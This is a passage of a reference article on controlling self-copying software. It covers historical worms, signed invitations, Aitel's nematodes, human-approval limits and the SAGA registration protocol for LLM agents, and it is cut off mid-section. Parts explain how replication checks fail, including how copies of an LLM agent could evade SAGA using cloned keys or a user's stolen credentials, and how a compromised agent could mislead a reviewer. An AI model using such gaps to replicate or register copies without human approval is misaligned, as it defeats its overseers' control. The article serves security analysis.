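# Gated authorisation of self-replicating software agents

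## Software that copies itself, and why its copying is controlled

A software agent is a program that pursues a task and chooses its actions without step-by-step human direction. Some agents can copy themselves, meaning that a running agent (the parent) starts a new instance of itself (the replica), often on another machine. In gated replication, copying is meant to succeed only if a guarded central service, the authorisation service, supplies something the replica needs. The idea appears under various names in work on beneficial computer worms, mobile agents, military cyber defence and identity systems for AI agents. Many of the designs never went beyond a proposal.

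Much ordinary software runs in many copies without causing concern. When traffic to a website rises, the operator's management software starts more instances of the web server on machines the operator owns, and shuts them down when traffic falls. The operator sets the number of instances and can count them. A mobile agent packs up its code and working data and resumes on another machine, which may belong to someone else. That machine's owner has installed software to receive such agents and can set terms for them. A malicious worm gets in without the owner's permission, through security flaws or guessed passwords, and the owner finds out afterwards. An authorisation service can govern extra instances on the operator's own machines and agents' visits to machines set up to receive them. It can do much less about a program that breaks in, because the machine that should refuse the copy no longer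 controls what it runs.

A program can move between computers without copying itself. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe Creeper, a demonstration program that B. Thomas built for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. Creeper would start printing a file, stop, and transfer itself with its files and state to another computer, so it occupied only one machine at a time. A later version by R. Tomlinson sometimes replicated as well as moved, and a companion program called Reaper travelled the network trying to find copies of Creeper and log them out. The owner of a program that copies itself has to ask how many copies there are, as well as where they may go.

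*The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) defines a worm as a program that runs without a host program and spreads complete working copies of itself to other computers. Spafford deliberately left intent out of the definition, so it covers both friendly and hostile programs. The two worms described below made few choices of their own and hardly count as agents in the modern sense, but people ran them on real networks, and their creators lost control of both.

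### Reasons for replication

The most common reason for software to copy itself is to spread work over idle machines. At Xerox, Shoch and Hupp used a worm to produce computer animation. One control machine held the model of the scene and sent out coordinates, and each copy of the worm computed a finished frame and returned it. They used another worm to test network hardware by loading a test program onto as many as 120 machines, so that every machine could exchange packets with every other. Without the worm, someone would have had to walk around the building to start the program by hand.

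Copies also let a service survive the loss of a machine. One of the Xerox worms was an alarm clock that telephoned people at a time they had set. Every copy held the full list of calls, so that a single crash would not lose a call.

Software can also be copied to repair a system. The Arpanet's packet switches could reload their program over the network from a neighbouring switch. Replacing software on a machine that an intruder has taken over is similar, with more at stake. Nobody can rely on the compromised software to fix itself, so a clean copy has to come from somewhere else. But an agent that can install itself on a damaged machine has much the same power as the intruder, so a defender who builds one has good reason to require authorisation before it copies itself.

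### The Xerox PARC worm

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where an Ethernet network connected more than 100 Alto computers. Many of the Altos stood idle at night, running a memory test. Shoch and Hupp used "worm" to mean one computation spread over several machines, and they called the program on each machine a segment. In the simplest version, every segment stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy.

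To reach that number, a segment sent a short query to one machine after another, working upwards through the network addresses from its own. If a machine was free, its memory test replied. The segment then sent the machine a request to restart over the network by the standard start-up procedure and load its program from the segment. The machine fetched the file and became a new segment.

A remote program could not seize an Alto, so a machine that was busy with someone's work never took part. Shoch and Hupp also left the disk driver out of every worm program, so a segment could not write on a disk that a user had left in the drive. The segments sent each other regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and assigned one machine to find a replacement.

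One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found dozens of Alto computers crashed. When they restarted the memory test on a machine, the worm promptly loaded its program there and crashed the machine again. They speculated that one copy of the program had been corrupted while moving between machines, so its start-up code no longer ran properly. Segments of the worm were still running in the building and searching for new hosts, but nobody could tell where, and some of the machines were behind locked doors.

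Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, and a separate control program now sent out a special packet that ordered every running segment to halt. This stopped the worm but left 100 dead machines around the building.

The worm had a size limit, but the limit counted only live segments, and each new machine failed before it could be counted. The worm therefore always fell short of its target size, so the rule meant to cap its growth caused it to keep copying itself to new machines.

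The researchers found other ways for the segment count to go wrong. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone disconnects the repeater between them, each segment treats the other as dead and starts a replacement. When the repeater is reconnected, the worm has four segments instead of two. A link that carried messages in only one direction caused similar trouble, because one segment could detect no problem while another kept trying to start a replacement.

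Shoch and Hupp concluded that the biggest problem in managing a worm was controlling its growth while keeping its behaviour stable. They made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that kept failing to receive reports would now treat itself as the source of the trouble and shut down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink or stop a worm that outgrew its limits. They report that after this early period the worms ran without fault until someone deliberately stopped them, and that one ran for over a month. Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, which sets conditions for acceptable replicating programs, writes that runaway worms forced the two to end the experiments, but their own article does not support this.

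### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his program on 2 November 1988. It exploited flaws in the mail and user-lookup services of Berkeley Unix, guessed passwords, and spread to thousands of machines. Spafford, who worked from three reverse-engineered versions of the code, found that the program destroyed no data. It did harm because copies piled up on the same computers until some could do no other work, and a few failed completely when they ran out of memory or room for further processes.

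Morris had included a check against this. A new copy tried to connect to a fixed port (a numbered connection point) on its own machine, where an established copy would be listening. If something answered, the two exchanged numbers to confirm that they were the same program. They then exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even determined which copy should quit. In principle, this leaves one copy per machine.

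One copy in seven skipped the check and took no part in it afterwards, so the check could slow the build-up of copies but not cap it. According to Spafford, Morris probably added this exception because he feared that an administrator could put a fake worm on the port and trick the real ones into quitting. If *n* copies arrive on a machine, about *n*/7 of them stay permanently even when everything else works, so 70 arrivals leave about ten permanent copies. The chance that a machine has no permanent copy after *n* arrivals is (6/7)ⁿ, which is 21% at ten arrivals.

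The rest of the mechanism was also faulty, because any error during the exchange made a copy permanent. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, traced several causes of these errors. If several copies reached a clean machine within roughly 5 to 20 seconds of each other, none found a listener and all tried to become the listener. One succeeded, and the others gave up and were immune to checking from then on. On a slow or busy machine, the exchange could exceed its time limit, with the same result. Each surviving copy slowed the machine further, which made the next failure more likely.

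A copy that lost the draw only set a marker to quit later. Before quitting, it gathered its lists of hosts and users and tried the obvious passwords and ten words from its built-in dictionary. It could keep infecting other machines in the meantime. This was made worse because, as Spafford describes the main routine, a new copy attacked other hosts before it checked its own machine for other copies.

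Eichin and Rochlis think the reinfection exposed the program, because overloaded machines drew attention. They also call the check's authentication weak. The numbers that copies used to recognise each other were part of the program, so anyone who captured a copy could learn to imitate one. Morris had no way to make a reply that only a genuine copy could give, and he chose to ignore some of the replies.

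### Keys, signatures, credentials and tokens

Digital signatures provide such a means, as long as the secret key used to make them stays off the machines where the copies run. A program generates two very large numbers together, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a message, a program uses the message and the private key to compute a short piece of data called the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then run a test that succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message, so changing even one character makes it fail. For the schemes in common use, nobody has published a practical way for today's computers to work out the private key from the public one.

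Key pairs can also keep messages secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Designers usually encrypt large files, such as programs, with a single secret key that both sides share, because this is faster.

A valid signature shows who signed a message and that the text is intact, but not that the message is recent, so an eavesdropper could record an approval and present it again later. To prevent this, designers add an expiry time or have the requester supply a fresh random number that the signer must include. A signature also does not show that the signer judged well or that the key was not stolen.

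A credential is data that proves to others who an agent is or what it may do. A common form is the certificate, a statement signed by an issuer that others trust, such as "this public key belongs to agent A". The agent must also prove that it holds the matching private key, usually by signing a random number that the other party has just generated. A token is a small credential, usually signed and short-lived, that grants a stated permission, such as starting one replica on a named machine before two o'clock. Many tokens grant that permission to whoever presents them.

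Keys and tokens are data, so a parent agent that copies its whole memory copies them too. Two agents with the same private key give identical proofs of identity, and nobody checking those proofs can tell the agents apart. A designer who needs to distinguish copies must give each one its own key and stop the parent from passing its key on, for instance by keeping it in hardware that signs messages but never releases the key.

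### Request, decision, grant and enforcement

Most gated designs follow the same steps. For example, when an agent that monitors a company's network from machine A needs a second instance on machine B, it sends the authorisation service a signed request that identifies the agent, the destination and the purpose. It may attach an attestation, which is evidence of what software is running and where, usually signed by hardware or a trusted platform.

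The service checks the signature and compares the request with its rules, such as whether B is an approved machine and how many replicas already exist. The decision may be automatic or may wait for a person. If the service approves the request, it issues a grant that the parent could not have made itself. A carefully limited grant names B, covers one copy and expires soon. Many grants are leases, which lapse at a set time unless the service renews them. The service may also be able to revoke a grant early. To limit a grant to a single use, someone must keep a record of used tokens, because a token that has already been used will still pass the signature check.

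The last step is enforcement, which depends on what the service withholds when it does not issue a grant. If it withholds permission, the parent can still make a copy unless some program checks for permission and stops without it. If it withholds credentials, the copy may run on machine B, but databases, networks and other agents will reject it. Withholding code or keys leaves the copy itself incomplete, because part of the program is missing or machine B holds an encrypted file that it cannot run.

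The enforcement point is the component that blocks an action when authorisation is missing. It can be the agent itself, the receiving machine, or a service that the copy must use, and the strength of the design depends on which it is.

The PARC worm and the Morris worm both relied on code inside each copy to limit their numbers. A damaged program was enough to defeat the limit at PARC, and Morris's check failed because of its own exceptions and errors. A check in an agent's own code is even less trustworthy if the agent chooses its own actions or has been altered by an attacker. The emergency packet at PARC also depended on the copies, and it worked because the surviving segments were still sound enough to act on it.

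The Altos were a better enforcement point, because a worm could not get into a busy machine, whatever the state of the worm's code. This protection works only on machines that make the check and cannot be broken into. The Unix machines of 1988 had passwords and access rules, but the Morris worm bypassed them.

If a service is secure, a check there works even when the copy and its host are both hostile. But the check limits only what the copy can do through that service. The copy can still use the processor it runs on and reach anything that requires no credential. An agent that has its complete program and can obtain a machine, an ability researchers now test for in AI systems, may never encounter a check unless its task requires something that only a checking service can provide.

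## Asking permission before each copy

In the simplest gated designs, the agent already has its complete code and could run on the target machine immediately, but it does not yet have permission.

### Cohen's invitation file

Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, described a maintenance program that would ask permission in a 1991 essay, *A Case for Benevolent Viruses*. The program would copy itself across a network and do routine jobs on each machine, such as deleting temporary files. Before installing itself on a machine, it would look for a file with a particular name, which an administrator who wanted the program would create as an invitation. If the file was missing, the program would leave the machine alone. Juan Tapiador notes in a history of beneficial worms on his blog 3OHA (2022) that Cohen's essay reports no practical experience with them.

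Administrators could look for conflicts with their other software before creating the file, and Bontchev thought they could shut down every running copy by deleting it. Deleting the file works only if each copy keeps checking for it after starting.

Bontchev objected that the program checked only the file's name. Nothing in the file showed who had created it, so any person or program that could write a file of that name to the machine could issue an invitation.

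He also pointed out that Cohen's examples were shell scripts, plain-text programs that anyone can edit. An attacker could delete the lines that checked for the file, add something harmful and release the result. A signature on the invitation would not help, because the altered program would never read the invitation. The receiving machine could not detect the change either, because the scripts carried no proof that they were genuine.

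### Prompts and polling

A program can also ask the user for permission. Cruncher, a family of viruses that compressed the files they infected on MS-DOS computers, asked before installing itself in memory. A user could change a setting to approve every request in advance, but no setting refused every request. Bontchev thought refusal should have been the default. Another virus, by Mark Ludwig, asked permission before encrypting disks. According to Bontchev, it reportedly sometimes installed itself after the user had said no.

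Bontchev rejected prompts mainly because they interrupt other work. In his example, a program urgently has to run for the first time on a hospital computer that controls life-critical equipment. A virus halts the program to ask for permission to infect it. If no operator is nearby to answer, the delay could kill the patient.

An invitation file avoids the interruption because the administrator has answered in advance. But programs then have to search for invitations, and Bontchev expected this constant polling to overload a large network with many such programs. If 1,000 different programs each checked a million machines once a day, the network would carry a billion checks a day, almost all of them unsuccessful. He therefore proposed that the owner of a machine send out an invitation instead, and that the program's distributors wait for it.

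### Bontchev's signed invitations

Bontchev presented his scheme in 1994 at the conference of EICAR, a European antivirus organisation, a date that both 3OHA and *Are There Good Viruses?*, a web page on the same debate, give. It works as follows:

1. A company writes a program and places it in a public repository, which passes it on to other repositories.
2. The company publishes an announcement that contains a public key for the program, and signs the announcement with its own key.
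3. An administrator who wants the program checks the signature and posts an invitation in a public place, such as a newsgroup. The invitation names the program, the site and the way in, for example a dedicated port. The administrator signs it with the key of the machine's owner.
4. The repositories watch for invitations, and the one nearest to the site sends the program.
5. The program connects through the named entry point and presents a signature made with the program's private key. The site tests this signature with the public key from the announcement.
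6. If the administrator agrees, the installed copy then watches for invitations from nearby sites and sends further copies to them.

(Bontchev writes that the company and the site sign with their public keys, evidently a slip for private keys.)

The program can check the invitation's signature to confirm that the machine's owner asked for it, and the site can check the program's signature to confirm that it received the program it requested. The second check would also detect accidental damage of the kind that Shoch and Hupp suspected at PARC. The program does not install itself without a verified invitation that is still active.

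If the company hid something malicious in the program, the user could prove where it came from, but only after the damage was done. Bontchev considered this risk no greater than that of Microsoft shipping a Trojan horse with its word processor.

Administrators could also order a copy to terminate itself. They would sign the order with the private key of the machine the copy runs on, so that an attacker could not shut down a program the site depended on.

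Bontchev does not say who holds the program's private key. The company could sign the finished program once and keep the key. Every copy would then carry the same signature, which is enough to show that the code is unaltered. But he also suggests encrypting private messages with the program's public key, which a copy could read only if it held the private key. Anyone who received such a copy could extract the key and sign an altered version.

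Old invitations are also a problem, because anyone can post them again and Bontchev gives them no expiry date. The receiving machine can deal with this by keeping its own record of which invitations are open. An administrator can then withdraw an invitation by changing that record.

In this scheme, each site gives permission separately, and nobody decides the total number of copies. The company can stop supplying the program, but copies that already serve their neighbours can continue without the company.

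Bontchev did not build the scheme. He acknowledged that it needed a reliable way to distribute public keys and widely used software to check signatures, and that neither existed yet. Even his most successful example of useful self-replication, distributing antivirus updates inside a company, relied on file names and directory paths for recognition.

### Asking a server about the target

Bontchev's scheme works only on machines with software that can receive and check the program. Dave Aitel, a researcher at the security company Immunity, wanted programs that could also reach machines without it. In his conference slides, *Nematodes*, Aitel (2005) uses "nematode" for a controlled worm with a beneficial purpose, after the worms that people use against garden and crop pests. A nematode would typically enter a machine through a security flaw, as a malicious worm does, and could then install a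 patch or report to a central server.

Aitel argued that large networks are badly documented, that machines constantly join and leave them, and that a scanner in one part of a network often cannot see the rest. HITB's *Good worms back on the agenda* (2006) quotes him as saying that nematodes could "turn every host into a scanner", so that a company would not need to buy a scanning system for each part.

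A program that enters a machine through a flaw does not get permission from that machine, so the permission has to come from somewhere else. Aitel called this permission a mandate, the legal authority to attack a given machine. People who test a network by hand usually know where their target is, work slowly enough to verify each step, and can easily keep a log. A nematode has to rely on outside indicators to determine where it is running and where it may go next, and its records are scattered across many machines.

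One of his solutions was the nematoken, an answer from a server that the network's owner controls. The slides illustrate it with the domain name system (DNS), which translates Internet names into numerical addresses. Before a copy attacks a machine, it joins the machine's address to the domain name of the token server and looks up the combined name. If the name exists, the copy may attack.

According to Aitel, the server should answer only requests about networks the owner has cleared, both as starting points and as targets. The check fails closed, meaning that if the server is down, no name comes back and a copy that follows the rule does not spread further.

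DNS is convenient because nearly every network lets its machines use it, but it is a weak way to deliver permission. Ordinary DNS replies are unsigned, so someone who controls the replies on a network can change a no to a yes. Intermediate DNS servers also store replies for a while, so a copy can receive a yes after the owner has withdrawn it.

### Private addresses and the whitegraph

An IP address may not identify a single machine. Internet standards reserve some ranges for internal use, including every address that begins with 192.168, and any organisation or household can use them. A company's file server and a computer in a stranger's home may both have the address 192.168.1.2. If the token server approves that address, the approval applies to both machines.

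The server can resolve some of this ambiguity by checking where the request comes from. It should not answer a request from a hotel's network, even if the request is about an address that the company also uses. But DNS requests usually pass through an intermediate server, and the token server receives that server's address. If a laptop in the hotel still sends its lookups through the company's DNS server, they seem to come from inside the company.

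Aitel also proposed a "whitegraph", a list of permitted pairs of source and target. In his example, a copy may attack machines whose addresses begin with 192.168.1 only from an address beginning with 192.168.2. (The slide has "192.68.2", apparently a misprint.) The copy has to store where it came from and check this against the graph before each move. Aitel noted that this is a complicated task for a very small program.

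A whitegraph takes more work to write than a list of approved networks. With 50 networks there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ordered pairs, counting copies within a single network, and the owner has to allow or forbid each one. Rules that cover many addresses at once reduce the work, but they make it easier to allow a pair by mistake.

If the graph allows copying from network A to network B and from B to C, but not from A to C, a program that starts in A can still reach C through B. The owner therefore has to work out every network the program can reach from its starting point. One mistakenly permitted pair of networks can let the program into a network and every network reachable from it.

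Private addresses are also a problem here, because a stranger's network may contain both ranges in a permitted pair. The stored history does not solve this, because it records each copy the program makes but does not change when someone carries a laptop running a copy to another building.

Aitel's proposal was at an early stage. In his results for the first version, he describes a program that replicated and did nothing else useful, and he mentions neither a token lookup nor a whitegraph.

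### Criticism of nematodes

One objection was that companies already had safer tools. In *Kill Pests, Dont Spread Them*, Seltzer (2005) asked why a company would not install a patch management system, which distributes updates from a central server, and quarantine every machine outside it. He argued that a nematode would need the same access rights on a well-secured machine as an ordinary management program, and he saw little difference between the two. He also wrote that nematodes spread slowly and involve frequent human verification, but in his slides Aitel was describing attacks that people run by hand.

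Others disagreed about how unusual the idea was. On the security mailing list funsec, Roland Dobbins called Aitel "dead wrong". Weimer (2005), in *Re: Nematodes*, replied that nematodes resemble automatic software updates, and asked why people should not do on their own networks what Microsoft does worldwide. Unlike an automatic update, however, a nematode can enter a computer that is not already running a program to accept it.

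Nicholas Weaver and Dan Ellis developed the objection further in *White Worms Don't Work*, an article in the magazine *;login:* (2006). They argued that anyone who can set up tokens on the target machines, or an authorisation server, can set up patch management instead, with much less risk. Patch management reaches exactly the machines where the owner has installed it. If the owner has no legitimate access to a machine, infecting it is a crime in most countries, whatever the intention.

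They also asked what would happen if the whitegraph contained an error or missed a case, such as a laptop carrying a nematode into somebody else's private network. A wrong entry in a scanner's target list affects only the machines that match it, but a nematode with the same wrong entry can keep copying itself from those machines to others.

Their argument is convincing for tokens on the target, because someone who can install a token there can also install an update program. It is weaker against a token server, which can authorise a whole range of addresses even if nobody knows which machines are using them. Aitel had such networks in mind. But unrecorded machines are also the ones whose ownership is least certain. A visitor's laptop may receive an address in the authorised range and pass the check, although the visitor never gave permission.

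Aitel defended the idea when Naraine (2005) interviewed him for *Nematodes: The Making of Beneficial Network Worms*. He called his work a "research-level proof of concept" and said that a programmer could strictly control what a nematode does. He also concluded in his slides that a nematode system can decide whether it may attack a machine. He told Naraine that businesses would be able to buy such technology within five years. Seventeen years later, Tapiador wrote that nematodes had never found a niche or proved really useful.

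### Who carries out the check

In Cohen's and Aitel's designs, the program itself enforces the permission check, so the check works only if nobody has altered the program. Aitel's token server cannot stop a copy that skips the lookup, even if the server is perfectly secure and always answers correctly.

| Design | Who gives permission | Where the check runs | Effect on an altered program |
|---|---|---|---|
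| Cohen's invitation file | Administrator of the receiving machine | In the program | None if the program skips the check |
| Bontchev's signed invitation | Owner of the receiving machine | On the receiving machine | The signature test fails at the entry point |
| Aitel's nematoken | Operator of the token server | In the program | None if the program skips the lookup |
| Aitel's whitegraph | Author of the graph | In the program | None if the program ignores or replaces the graph |

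Self-enforced checks are still useful for preventing mistakes by a program that works as its author intended, such as copying itself into a neighbouring company's network.

Aitel also suggested that a nematode could look for a special management program on the target and treat its presence as permission. If the nematode only looks for the program, this check has the same weakness as Cohen's file. The management program can enforce permission only if it controls access to the target and can refuse to start the copy.

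A system could combine Bontchev's check on the receiving machine with a central decision. The parent would request a signed token from an authorisation service. The token would name the receiving machine and include an expiry time and a fingerprint of the approved code, which is a short value computed from the file that in practice changes if anyone alters it. The receiving machine would check that the service signed the token, that the token names this machine and has not expired, and that the fingerprint matches the code it received. It would also record the token so that nobody could use it there again. An altered program would fail the fingerprint check, and a thief could not use the token on another machine that makes the same checks.

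Two gaps would remain. The fingerprint covers the program but not necessarily the working data the parent sends with it. Many agents take their goals and instructions from that data, so an altered parent could send approved code with harmful instructions. Also, a program that breaks in through a flaw, as the Morris worm did, bypasses the check.

### Human approval of every copy

A person, rather than an automatic rule, can decide whether to allow each copy. Scientists have proposed this as an international limit for AI systems. At a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from China and other countries, produced a statement on "red lines" that AI development should not cross. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), by the research organisation FAR.AI, names Yoshua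 Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among those who called for such limits. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that 24 experts signed the statement.

Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help. The rule covers exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

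This demanding standard concerns what a system can do, so a system that can copy itself but has instructions to ask first would not meet it. The standard also requires help, which suggests that a person must take part in making the copy, for example by starting the receiving machine or supplying a key. Because the standard covers new systems too, a fingerprint test, which looks for known code, is not enough by itself. An agent could write a different program with the same abilities, and the test would not recognise it.

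Human approval also limits how fast agents can copy themselves. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to examine a request, which allows 30 decisions an hour. If agents send 100 requests an hour, the queue grows by 70 every hour. After an eight-hour day, 560 requests are waiting, which would take the reviewer almost 19 hours to clear.

Delays become long even before requests exceed the reviewer's capacity. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and decisions vary in length, the average time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. Here μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 30, the average is 6 minutes at 20 requests an hour, 20 minutes at 27 and a full hour at 29. A tired or hurried reviewer can shorten the queue by approving requests without reading them, but those approvals provide little control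 over copying.

One advantage of slow review is that it keeps the number of agents from growing exponentially. If every agent makes one copy an hour, a single agent becomes 1,024 after ten hours. If every copy has to wait for the same reviewer, who approves every request but can handle only 30 an hour, there are 182 agents after ten hours. This holds only if a copy cannot start without approval.

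Some self-copying software, such as a program that defends against a worm, must spread too quickly for a person to approve each copy. Weaver and Ellis simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines, with each copy trying 200 addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion. At that rate, the number of infected machines at first doubles about every 50 seconds, and half the machines are infected after roughly 15 minutes. A reviewer who takes two minutes per request would approve only seven defensive copies in those 15 minutes.

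In the simulation, the defensive worm needed no permission and spread as fast as the malicious one. It was released after the malicious worm had infected only 30 machines, yet it protected fewer than 3% of the victims in the median run. Removing human approval would not have been enough for the defensive worm to reach most victims first.

Weaver and Ellis also give a reason to keep a person involved. They warn that a false alarm could be catastrophic if it released a ready-made defensive worm, and the best worm detectors of the time raised slightly more than one false alarm a day. A reviewer could stop such a release, but only with evidence beyond the alarm. Someone reviewing an agent's request to copy also needs independent evidence, because a compromised agent can give a false account of what it would copy and why.

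People can save time by deciding in advance. Bontchev's administrators do this when they post an invitation, so nobody has to be present when the program arrives. An organisation could go further and approve up to 20 copies, to be made on a named group of servers before Friday, with software checking each request against those terms. This would meet the Beijing statement's requirement of explicit approval only if one approval can cover many copies. The statement's requirement of human assistance is harder to meet, since the copying would go ahead without anyone's help after the initial approval.

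## Issuing credentials to each copy

The services a copy needs can refuse its requests if it lacks a credential that traces back to the authorisation service, even if nobody can stop the copy from starting. An altered program cannot skip this check, because the check runs outside the copy.

### Registration in SAGA

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for agents that make decisions using a large language model (LLM), the type of AI model behind chatbots. The researchers, at Northeastern University, built and tested the system. It is intended for agents that run on people's own devices and contact each other, as when Alice's calendar agent arranges a meeting with Bob's. The authorisation service, called the Provider, keeps one register of users and another of agents.

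A user signs up with an email address, a password and a signing key pair. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the owners of public keys, certifies the user's public key. An outside identity service then confirms to the Provider that the user is a real person.

After that, the user can register agents. For each one, the user chooses a name and states the device, network address and port where it will run. The user also generates a key pair for encrypted connections, a long-term access key pair and a batch of one-time key pairs. The user then signs the agent's details and every one-time public key. The Provider receives the public keys and the agent keeps the private ones. If the signatures are valid and no other agent has the same name or location, the Provider signs the record. The agent can show this signature to other agents as proof of registration.

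Each agent also has a contact policy, in which its owner lists who may approach it and how many one-time keys each may have. In one example, Alice's calendar agent may have 15 keys, any calendar agent at her company 10, and any agent at the company 25. Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules, and the Provider applies the most specific one, which allows 15.

### From one-time key to access token

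If Bob's agent wants to contact Alice's agent, the following happens:

1. Bob's agent asks the Provider for access. The Provider checks the contact policy of Alice's agent, sends its address, its public keys and a single one-time key, and deducts one from the allowance of Bob's agent.
2. Bob's agent checks Alice's signatures on this information. It then opens a connection to Alice's agent using TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, and the two agents verify each other's certificates.
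3. Bob's agent sends the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own registration.
4. Alice's agent verifies the signature. The two agents then compute the same secret key without sending it over the network.
5. Alice's agent creates an access token that contains a random number, the time of issue, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the public access key of Bob's agent. It encrypts the token with the shared key, stores it and sends it to Bob's agent.
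6. Bob's agent attaches the token to each request. Alice's agent checks that the token belongs to Bob's agent, has not expired and still has requests left.

The Provider takes no further part until the token runs out and Bob's agent needs another one-time key.

The shared key in step 4 comes from Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Everyone knows a prime number *p* and a base *g*. Alice's agent has a secret number *x* and publishes *g*ˣ mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*ˣ by *p*. Bob's agent has a secret *y* and publishes *g*ʸ mod *p*. Each agent raises the other's public number to the power of its own secret, and both get *g*ˣʸ mod *p*. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *x* = 6 and *y* = 15, the public numbers are 8 and 19. Alice's agent computes 19⁶ mod 23 and Bob's computes 8¹⁵ mod 23, and both get 2. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover the secrets from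 the public values.

In SAGA, *x* is the private half of the one-time key and *y* is the private half of the long-term access key of Bob's agent. An eavesdropper who obtains the one-time public key cannot compute the shared key, but a copy of Bob's agent that has the agent's private keys can.

### Tests of SAGA

Syros and colleagues programmed eight hostile agents. Their attacks included connecting without a certificate, using an expired token, presenting a token issued to another agent and contacting an agent whose policy excluded them. The system refused seven. It accepted the other, which had a valid token, but only until the token reached its limits.

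In the researchers' measurements, the Provider took about 194 milliseconds of computation to register a user and about 213 milliseconds to register an agent, each of which happens only once. Creating or checking a token took roughly a millisecond or less.

The researchers then had pairs of agents schedule a meeting, prepare an expense report from emails and write a blog post, using two OpenAI models and Qwen-2.5, an open model that they ran themselves. All the agents completed their tasks. For the timings, the researchers assumed one agent in Asia, the other in Europe, the Provider on the US west coast, and ten requests per token. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task, which was 0.59% of the 28 seconds that the expense report took without SAGA, 0.32% of the 51 seconds for the meeting and 0.05% of the six minutes for the blog post. (The paper gives its upper figure of 0.6% for the meeting,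 evidently by mistake.) These percentages are low mainly because the language models are slow, and the delay would take up a larger share of the running time in a program that made many quick requests.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGA*, the slides for their talk at the NDSS security conference, that they also checked the protocol with Verifpal and ProVerif, two tools that search a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The slides give a capacity of about 270 million agents for a Provider that runs on several groups of machines. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom also worked on SAGA, write in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* that SAGA discusses such a replicated Provider without implementing one. Their statement is hard to reconcile with the measurements in the slides.

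### Unregistered copies in SAGA

Syros and colleagues consider an attacker who instructs an agent to copy itself, on the same device or someone else's, without registering the copy. The parent can give the copy all its private keys and current tokens. Their answer is that only users can register agents, so the copy cannot get its own identity. It has to use its parent's and can do only what the parent could do.

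Sharing the parent's name limits the damage that copies can do. The Provider counts one-time keys by agent name, and the receiving agent counts the requests on each token, so ten copies under one name share a single allowance. If the user deactivates the parent, the Provider stops giving one-time keys to every copy that uses its name. Other agents look for the parent at its registered address, so a copy elsewhere does not receive their messages.

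A copy can send messages from an address other than the registered one, because none of SAGA's checks compares the two. Ten copies can also contact ten agents at once and use up their shared allowance much faster than one agent could. SAGA does not limit how many copies exist or what they do on websites and machines that do not use it.

The claim that an agent cannot register its own copies depends on the agent not having the user's password and signing key. The user is verified as a real person only once, at sign-up. To register an agent afterwards, the user logs in with the password and signs the agent's details with the key. A program that had both could do the same, and the Provider would receive a valid request that appeared to come from a verified human.

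Syros and colleagues assume that nobody steals these credentials, and they state that the protocol depends on keeping agents from registering other agents without human oversight. The assumption is demanding when agents run on a person's own device and can read its data and use its tools. The test of self-registration does not cover stolen credentials, because the hostile agent failed the human check at sign-up and did not have the password and signing key of a user who had already passed.

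An agent with those credentials could register new agents, which could together obtain more one-time keys than copies sharing one identity. The Provider keeps a separate allowance for each agent name, and a policy can cover all of a user's agents with one rule. The example policy allows each of Bob's agents 100 one-time keys, so ten new agents registered in his account could together obtain 1,000, if the owner of the agent they contact had uploaded that many. The registration steps set no maximum number of agents per user.

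A user could reduce this risk by keeping the signing key in a device that signs only when someone presses a button. In SAGA, the same key signs every one-time key, so a batch of 100 would need 100 presses. A practical version would need a separate key for registering agents, or a device that can approve a batch at once.

Someone who wants to run self-copying agents can also get around a check that users are human by verifying their own identity and then handing the account to an agent. The agents would still be traceable to that person if the Provider is honest. Laws and colleagues point out that a compromised Provider could admit users without checking them.

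### The cloned-credential problem

Agents with the same private key look alike to every service, and this old problem also affects SAGA. The formal analysis of SAGA shows that whoever completes the protocol holds the agent's keys, but several programs may hold the same keys.

Farmer, Guttman and Swarup explained in *Security for Mobile Agents* that an agent travelling between machines cannot carry a usable key onto an untrusted machine, because "Someone will peek." The machine that runs the agent has to be able to read its code and any data it needs there. Yee (1997) likewise wrote in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* that, with standard methods, agents had no hope of keeping keys secret from a malicious server.

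Farmer and colleagues concluded that a system cannot reliably distinguish an agent from its clone. The agent's author and sender sign the parts that stay fixed during its journey. They are not present when the agent clones itself and cannot sign anything new, so the clone has the same signed parts as the original. The two can differ only in their unsigned parts, which someone may have altered.

They suggested leaving the keys with trusted machines instead. When an agent needs to send a message, the machine it runs on sends the message through a secure channel and states which agent it came from. They proposed that an agent that books flights only make a reservation. The customer's own computer, which holds the payment key, would complete the purchase.

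This moves the question from the agent to the machine, and a hostile machine can misreport what it is running. Farmer and colleagues saw no reliable way to tell remotely whether the software that runs an agent had been tampered with, without some prior assurance about the machine's hardware and operating system.

### Ways to tell copies apart

If a computer's security chip holds the private key and never releases it, a program that moves to another machine has to leave the key behind. Binding an agent to a device through signatures alone is weaker. *MAGIQ* (2026), a SAGA-like design that uses cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, binds each agent to its user and device this way, but the agent stores its own private keys locally.

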